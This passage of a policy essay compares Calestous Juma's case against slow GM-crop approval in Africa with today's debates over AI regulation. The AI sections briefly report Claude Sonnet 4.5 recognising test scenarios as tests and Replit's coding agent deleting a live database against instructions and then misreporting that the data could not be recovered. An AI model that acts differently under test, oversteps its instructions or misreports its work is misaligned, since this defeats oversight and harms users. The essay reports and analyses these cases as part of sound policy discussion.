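Burkina Faso nevertheless gave up Bt cotton in 2016. Dowd-Uribe, Rock and colleagues (2023) recount in *Bridging the gap?* that the GM variety produced inferior lint, the fibre that cotton companies sell, and that the companies lost heavily. A survey of farm profits would have missed this loss because it fell further down the chain. Dowd-Uribe and colleagues also cite later research which found that only the best-capitalised farmers made significant gains, while less wealthy ones lost money. Regulation was not the obstacle. If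 anything, the project might have been saved by longer trials that tested the fibre as well as the pest control, which is how Juma's co-evolutionary regulation should work.

Kenya fits his complaint much better. In 2012 a French team led by Gilles-Eric Séralini published a paper claiming that GM maize bred to tolerate the weedkiller Roundup caused cancer in rats. (Juma and Gordon mistakenly describe it as a Bt variety.) That November the Kenyan cabinet banned imports of GM food on health grounds. European food safety regulators found the study defective, and the journal retracted it in 2013. A short suspension while experts checked the study would have been defensible, but Kenya kept the ban for almost nine years after the retraction, until the cabinet lifted it in October 2022 during a severe drought.

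Opponents then went to court. Kenya's Environment and Land Court dismissed one challenge in October 2023, but in March 2025 the Court of Appeal blocked GM imports again while it considered an appeal by the Kenyan Peasants League. *Genetically modified crops in Kenya* (2024), published by Alliance for Science, which campaigns for biotechnology, estimates that Bt maize could bring Kenyan farmers and consumers between $33 million and $445 million. The top of that range is more than 13 times the bottom, so the estimate is better evidence that Kenya is losing something than of how much. The import ban also did not stop all GM farming, since Kenya approved Bt cotton for planting in 2019 while the ban was in force.

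### Which crops reached farmers

By 2025 African farmers were growing only a few GM food crops. South Africa had maize and soybeans. Nigeria had the cowpea and, since 2024, a maize bred to resist insects and tolerate drought. Ghana released the cowpea in 2024.

Dowd-Uribe and colleagues built a database of GM crop research in Africa and counted 172 varieties in 19 countries. Only about 13% of the projects had reached the market. No variety developed solely by public institutions had done so, and funders or developers had suspended 61% of those public projects. The researchers accept that slow biosafety laws and high compliance costs explain part of this. But the main partnerships that offer a company's genes to African farmers without a technology fee all started by 2008, in countries with quite different rules. By 2023 they had produced only the Nigerian cowpea. Several were trying to add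 traits that need more than one gene, which are hard to breed into a good variety. Others lost their backers. Monsanto withdrew from a Bt cotton project in Ghana in 2016 after several years of field trials, and donors stopped funding a GM rice project in 2022 before it had produced anything to sell.

A defender of Juma could answer that backers lose patience partly because approval is slow and uncertain. That is plausible, and South Africa, which had a working approval system early, had 87% of Africa's GM crop area in 2019. But South Africa also has the large commercial farms that seed companies want as customers.

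Europe, which Juma blamed for Africa's caution, has begun to relax its rules for gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that edited plants fall under GM law. In December 2025, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to exempt edited plants from most of that law if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. The exemption excludes plants edited to tolerate weedkillers, and transgenic crops such as Bt maize stay under the old rules. Nigeria and Kenya had already adopted lighter rules for edited plants without foreign DNA, so they did not wait for Europe on this technology. *Beyond the Genome*, by Rock, Schnurr and colleagues, warns that promoters of gene editing in Africa are repeating the promises they once made for GM crops.

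### The critics' case

Many critics of GM crops in Africa argue that even a crop that is safe to eat may do little for a poor farmer, partly because of who owns the seed. Private companies hold the patents on the most useful genes and have little reason to serve farmers who save their own seed and cannot pay much for new seed. In Dowd-Uribe and colleagues' database, 88% of privately developed varieties are maize, cotton or soybean. Licences without a technology fee were meant to solve this, but the leaders of the Nigerian cowpea project have acknowledged that its seed is still expensive. The problem is less serious for cowpea than for hybrid maize, because cowpea mostly pollinates itself and saved seed keeps the trait, while farmers have to buy hybrid seed every season to keep the yield. Ownership affects how much of the gain a farmer keeps, but farmers can still benefit. Indian farmers,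 for example, made good profits in the early years despite paying more for Bt seed.

The critics have a stronger case when they say that breeders put the genes into the wrong plants. Farmers in Burkina Faso, especially the poorest, mostly grow creeping cowpeas that cover the ground between other crops. The insect-resistant cowpea is a bush type suited to being grown alone. In Uganda, donors gave priority to bananas with extra vitamins, although farmers wanted disease resistance. Juma and Gordon had recommended putting useful genes into good local varieties, which is right in principle, but by 2023 the cowpea project had worked with only three parent varieties, none of them creeping.

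Weak farm services are a further obstacle. Juma and Gordon argued that GM seed can partly make up for them, because farmers who have nobody to advise them on spraying can manage more easily with a plant that protects itself. That is sensible, but farmers still need to be able to afford the seed. Approval alone was not enough on South Africa's Makhathini Flats. Smallholders there took up Bt cotton quickly after 1998, but then the local credit system collapsed and they could no longer afford the seed. Dowd-Uribe and colleagues report that poor smallholders in the country have essentially stopped growing Bt cotton.

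Some critics would rather spend the money on agroecology, which manages pests and soil mainly through the choice and arrangement of plants. The best-known African example is the "push–pull" system developed at an insect research institute in Nairobi. Farmers plant desmodium, a legume that repels stem borer moths, between the rows of maize, and a border of grass that draws the moths away from the crop. Stem borers are the pest that Bt maize targets in Kenya, so a farmer who can use push–pull loses less from a ban on Bt maize. Wesseler and colleagues did not allow for this. But push–pull takes labour, land for the border and a lot of training, so weak farm services limit it too, probably more than they limit Bt seed. A farmer can also use both. Juma took this view in his *Statement on Agricultural Biotechnology* (2015), writing that he had argued for keeping biotechnology open to African farmers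 while serving as a trustee of institutions that promote organic farming.

### The Monsanto emails

Juma issued that statement on 30 September 2015, a day before the Boston Globe reported on the origins of his 2014 article about the risks of rejecting biotechnology. The Globe's *Harvard Professor Failed To Disclose Connection* (Krantz, 2015), which drew on emails obtained through a public records request, reported that Monsanto had suggested the article's topic, a headline and a summary of what it should say. The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Failed To Disclose Connection to Company in Paper* attributed the suggestions, made in August 2013, to Eric Sachs, who led Monsanto's regulatory policy and scientific affairs. Sachs wrote that a public relations firm would oversee production of the papers so that Monsanto would not be directly involved. The Genetic Literacy Project website published Juma's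 article in December 2014, and Juma did not disclose his connection to Monsanto.

Juma and a Harvard spokesperson both said that Monsanto had not paid him. He told the Globe that he had reused material from his 2011 book and had not changed his views. In his statement, he called it his "long-held view" that not adopting transgenic crops is riskier for Africa than adopting them, but he did not mention Monsanto.

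The record supports his claim that he already held these views. He published a book on biotechnology in 1989, and his blog post attacking Kenya's biosafety law and the Cartagena Protocol appeared seven months before Sachs's email. There is no evidence that Monsanto bought or changed his opinion. But he should have told his readers about the company's role, even though he wasn't paid and Harvard's conflict-of-interest policy covered only financial conflicts. Readers would reasonably have assumed that a Harvard professor had chosen his own subject and emphasis. Monsanto had also planned the arrangement to keep its involvement hidden.

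The episode is a good reason to check what evidence the 2014 article includes and omits. It has no bearing on whether Bt cotton raised yields in India, since other researchers collected those data. *Taking Root* discloses more about its backing, naming the Gates Foundation as the funder of the project behind it. The foundation also had a stake in the subject. It and the US government's aid agency together put about $350 million into GM crops for Africa between 2003 and 2021, according to Dowd-Uribe and colleagues.

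## How is his argument used against AI regulation, and does it hold there?

Juma died in 2017, before today's AI systems existed, and his brief remarks on AI mostly concerned jobs. Others have since used his argument against AI regulation, but there are few documented examples, and most come from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Thierer advocates permissionless innovation, a policy that by default lets people try new technologies without prior approval and has governments deal with problems as they appear.

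### Who cites Juma on AI

Thierer reviewed Juma's book in 2016 for the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most technology regulation, and predicted that the book would rank among the decade's most important works on innovation policy. Harvard's page for the book includes a commendation that calls it the past decade's best book on technology policy. The commendation is evidently Thierer's, although the page misspells his name as "Thierry".

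Thierer has made less use of Juma's argument in his work on AI. His 2022 essay for the Technology Liberation Front, *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, does not mention Juma in its text or its 50 notes. Four months earlier, writing about resistance to technology in general, he had called Juma's book "the best history on the topic". The clearest citation in his AI work is a footnote in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), which cites the book, without a page number, for the statement that opponents emerge whenever a new technology challenges the status quo. That is a fair summary of Juma's history, but a legislator can't use it to judge whether the opponents of a particular AI system are wrong.

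The most prominent mention of Juma is in a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, which his firm, a16z, published in October 2023. In place of notes and citations, Andreessen listed "patron saints" of techno-optimism, including Juma. The list also includes Friedrich Nietzsche and John Galt, an Ayn Rand character, so readers cannot tell what Andreessen took from Juma. He called the precautionary principle an enemy and wrote that slowing AI would cause preventable deaths, which he described as "a form of murder". According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was listening to him.

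Juma is an odd patron for Andreessen's manifesto, which lists "sustainability", "risk management" and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as names for a campaign against technology. Juma ran the secretariat of a UN environmental treaty, and the African Union panel he co-chaired told governments to build their capacity to assess risks.

### Similar arguments from others

Many people make arguments like Juma's about AI, but that doesn't show they took them from him. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue that extreme rhetoric about AI can lead to rules that block useful innovation, but they accept that algorithms can pose real threats. Communications of the ACM's *Counterpoint* defends permissionless innovation as the governing policy for AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which argues against premature technology laws, relies on Thierer's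 book for the point that fear of worst cases makes innovation less likely.

In June 2024 testimony, which the R Street Institute published, Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" on burdensome new AI rules. In May 2025 he told a congressional subcommittee that American AI firms risked being squeezed between overzealous European regulation and excessive state and local mandates. Juma made a similar complaint about European biosafety rules, but African governments depended on European trade and aid, while the United States is much freer to ignore EU rules.

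The closest parallel is in Africa. Yilma and Mutung'u, in *AI regulation in Africa*, observe that more than a dozen African countries and the African Union have adopted AI strategies, often modelled on the EU's approach. They want AI to be regulated, but in a way that reflects African conditions, which is what Juma wanted for biosafety. Others disagree about how fast to move. *Africa's AI moment*, a 2025 opinion piece in African Business, argues that Africa must embrace AI or fall further behind. Brookings' *Why Africa should sequence, not rush into AI* warns that unregulated AI could deepen dependency and unemployment in a continent where millions of young people enter the labour force each year. Juma's argument that poor countries should weigh their own risks could support either position, depending on how valuable the jobs and services turn out to be.

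### Where Juma and Thierer differ

Thierer noticed in 2016 that Juma gave policymakers a large role. Juma wanted "decisive leaders" to champion new technologies (p. 283) and expected governments to help balance the benefits and risks of automation. Thierer found these proposals vague and feared that "inclusive innovation" might let vested interests veto products they disliked. Juma, however, thought that excluding people was a major cause of their opposition to new technologies.

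Juma and Thierer differ most over permission. In his 2022 essay, Thierer wants developers to experiment first, with harm dealt with afterwards through the courts, product recalls and consumer protection law. One reason he gives is that agencies rarely revisit their rules. He cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that agencies had never updated 68% of US federal regulations. Juma meant his co-evolutionary regulation to avoid that problem, but it still requires scientists to get approval for field trials. He wanted approvals to come sooner and to rest on evidence, but did not propose abolishing them. A government that treated powerful AI systems as Juma wanted Africa to treat GM crops would probably approve them case by case, which is close to what Thierer calls "permissioned innovation" and opposes as a default.

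Juma and Thierer are closer on catastrophe. Thierer would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thought that autonomous weapons already met this test and that some police profiling might. Because he joins the conditions with "or", a catastrophic harm could qualify without being probable. But he also expects critics to prove a risk by weighing costs and benefits, which is difficult for a harm that has never happened. *The high price of regulating AI*, the R Street Institute's press summary of his position, sets the threshold at a concrete, near-term threat, which CFCs would not have met when manufacturers first put them in refrigerators.

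Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, again allowed precaution for some uses, such as pervasive facial recognition by police. He rejected pauses in AI development and a global regulator, mainly because he thought countries would not give up a capability that their adversaries were building. Juma's history is little help in assessing this objection, because a country that refused GM maize might lose part of its harvest but would not become more vulnerable to attack by a neighbour that grew it.

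### When does delay pay? An illustration

This example uses invented numbers to show what the choice between delay and release depends on. Suppose that a technology would bring 10 units of benefit a year and a government delays it for five years, so society forgoes 50 units. There is a 5% chance that the technology would cause a serious harm, and if it would, an 80% chance that research during the delay will reveal the harm in time to prevent it. On average, then, the delay prevents a loss equal to 4% of the full harm (0.05 × 0.80).

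| Harm if nobody prevents it | Monitoring after release | Delay saves | Delay costs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | None | 20 | 50 | Release |
| 5,000 | None | 200 | 50 | Delay |
| 5,000 | Stops the harm at a tenth | 20 | 50 | Release |

Without monitoring, delaying and releasing come out equal when the harm is 1,250 units. The 50 units are the forgone benefit in Juma's argument, and he was right that a regulator who ignores it will delay too often. But the 50 units alone don't establish that release is better, which also depends on the size of the harm and on what people can do about it later.

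Monitoring also has to be reliable. If a monitoring failure would lead to the full harm of 5,000, release is the better choice only if monitoring works at least five times in six. Delay, in turn, has to be likely enough to expose the harm. If five years of waiting had only a 20% chance of exposing the harm of 5,000, the delay would save 50 on average and only break even. This supports Thierer's point that people learn about many faults only by using a product. However, averages are a poor guide to a harm from which society could not recover, because no later benefits could make up for it.

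### How AI differs from GM crops

A regulator assessing Bt maize can test essentially the same plant that farmers will sow. An AI developer, however, can change a model at any time, and its users will find purposes for it that nobody tested. A model may also behave differently in a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised test scenarios as tests. This weakens the evidence from trials, on which co-evolutionary regulation depends. Unlike maize, AI also attracts criminals who want to misuse it, and a fault in one popular model can affect millions of people at once.

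Some differences between AI and GM crops favour experimentation with AI. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, whereas nobody can recall a gene that has spread among wild plants. Software tests can take days, while a crop trial needs at least one growing season, so AI regulators may learn a lot from a short delay and have less reason to impose a long one.

The newest AI systems also have no record comparable to the long one Juma could cite for GM crops in farmers' fields. Even a good record for one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

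### The case against early AI rules

*Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) makes a better case than the manifesto, though it does not cite Juma. It argues that regulators know too little about where a new technology is heading. The EU's first draft of its AI Act in 2021 runs to more than 100 pages but does not contain the phrase "large language model" or the word "generative". Within three years, generative AI had become the main regulatory concern.

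Bryan and Teodoridis also describe how rules can lock in a poor design. In the 1950s, engineers were researching dozens of types of nuclear reactor. By 1962, the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light-water reactors came to dominate, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. Bryan and Teodoridis see a similar danger in limits on the size of AI models. Larger models may prove easier to understand and control, so a limit meant to reduce risk could block safer models.

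They generally prefer to make firms liable for harm after it occurs, but recognise that this is hard to get right. If liability is too strict, firms innovate too little because they pay for the damage without capturing all of the benefit. Without liability, firms race to market with unsafe products. Juma's point that costly approval favours large companies also applies to AI.

This is a strong case against rules that prescribe a particular design or list the dangers in advance, but a weaker one against rules that regulators can revise. The EU added provisions on general-purpose models to the AI Act before adopting it in 2024, and the Atomic Energy Commission could have set a safety standard that any reactor might try to meet. Juma's preference for flexible standards over rigid laws addresses much of what Bryan and Teodoridis object to.

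### The case for precaution

Defenders of precaution can cite an exception that Bryan and Teodoridis report. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman show in a theoretical model that when harms are correlated and irreversible, and taxes cannot be tailored to each industry, a planner may want to keep a technology out of high-risk sectors until its use in safer ones has shown that the harms are unlikely. AI would then stay out of nuclear plants until people had learned to control it elsewhere. This resembles Juma's gradual approach, with the order of experiments depending on how much damage each could do.

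Liability also works badly for the largest harms. A court cannot compensate people who have died. And because a company cannot pay more than it is worth, the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost many times that amount.

Regulators may also see a harm too late. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, notes that the leading AI companies increasingly control the expertise and infrastructure that effective governance depends on. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that the institutions needed to govern transformative AI will take years to build, so society cannot wait until the technology arrives to start building them. A government could start without delaying any product, by hiring experts and requiring companies to report serious incidents. Nelson goes further in *Disrupting the Disruption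 Narrative* and treats governance as an essential part of AI innovation. Juma's account of refrigeration, in which safety standards helped the product succeed, supports Nelson more than it supports Andreessen.

The defenders still have to show that a particular rule would reduce the harm. A pause in one country does little if developers elsewhere continue, and that country would still forgo the benefits. But the defenders don't need to prove that disaster is likely. In the illustration, a 5% chance was enough to justify delay when the harm was large and nobody could contain it.

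### Narrow uses, released models and agents

Juma's reasoning holds best for narrow applications, such as software that reads medical scans. A hospital can compare the software's findings with those of its doctors, keep a doctor in charge and switch the system off if it performs badly. Requiring approval in advance need not stop such products. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. That number does not measure how many useful devices the process delayed or deterred, which is the loss Juma worried about, but it shows that case-by-case approval can coexist with a lot of innovation. Harm is harder to detect when the people affected have nothing to compare their treatment with. A job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects may never find out, which is a reason for rules such as New York City's requirement that employers audit hiring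 software for bias. Such audits are a modest precaution that still lets employers use the technology.

Released model weights are different because a developer can't recall the copies, see what people do with them or stop a user from training the safeguards away. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify them. If a released model were capable of very serious harm, nobody could count on monitoring to contain it, and the illustration would favour delay.

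Releasing weights also has benefits that Juma would have valued. A university in Nairobi can adapt a released model to local languages without a foreign company's permission, and he thought a lack of local input was one reason Africans had rejected GM crops. For most models, the danger is probably too small to outweigh these benefits. Withholding a model also achieves little if an equally capable one is already available. For the most capable models, a developer could offer access through its own servers first and release the weights later if no serious problem appeared. The delay would sacrifice fewer benefits than a ban, because people could use the model in the meantime.

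Autonomous agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, fall between these cases. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to make no changes. The agent wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, but he restored them. People can tolerate and learn from this kind of failure because the harm was immediately obvious and reversible. A more serious case came to light that November, when Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code agent to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign and closed the accounts, but the attackers had already broken into a few of their targets, and closing accounts does not recover stolen data.

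Juma's method suits AI agents well if regulators and companies apply it before an agent has wide powers. A company could first let an agent work on copies of its files, then on real files that it can restore, and only later let it send payments or operate machinery. Each step would produce evidence about the next, as a greenhouse trial does for a field trial. This works as long as somebody can observe the agent and shut it down. A developer can't observe or shut down an agent that runs on released weights, so it has to take any precautions before the release.
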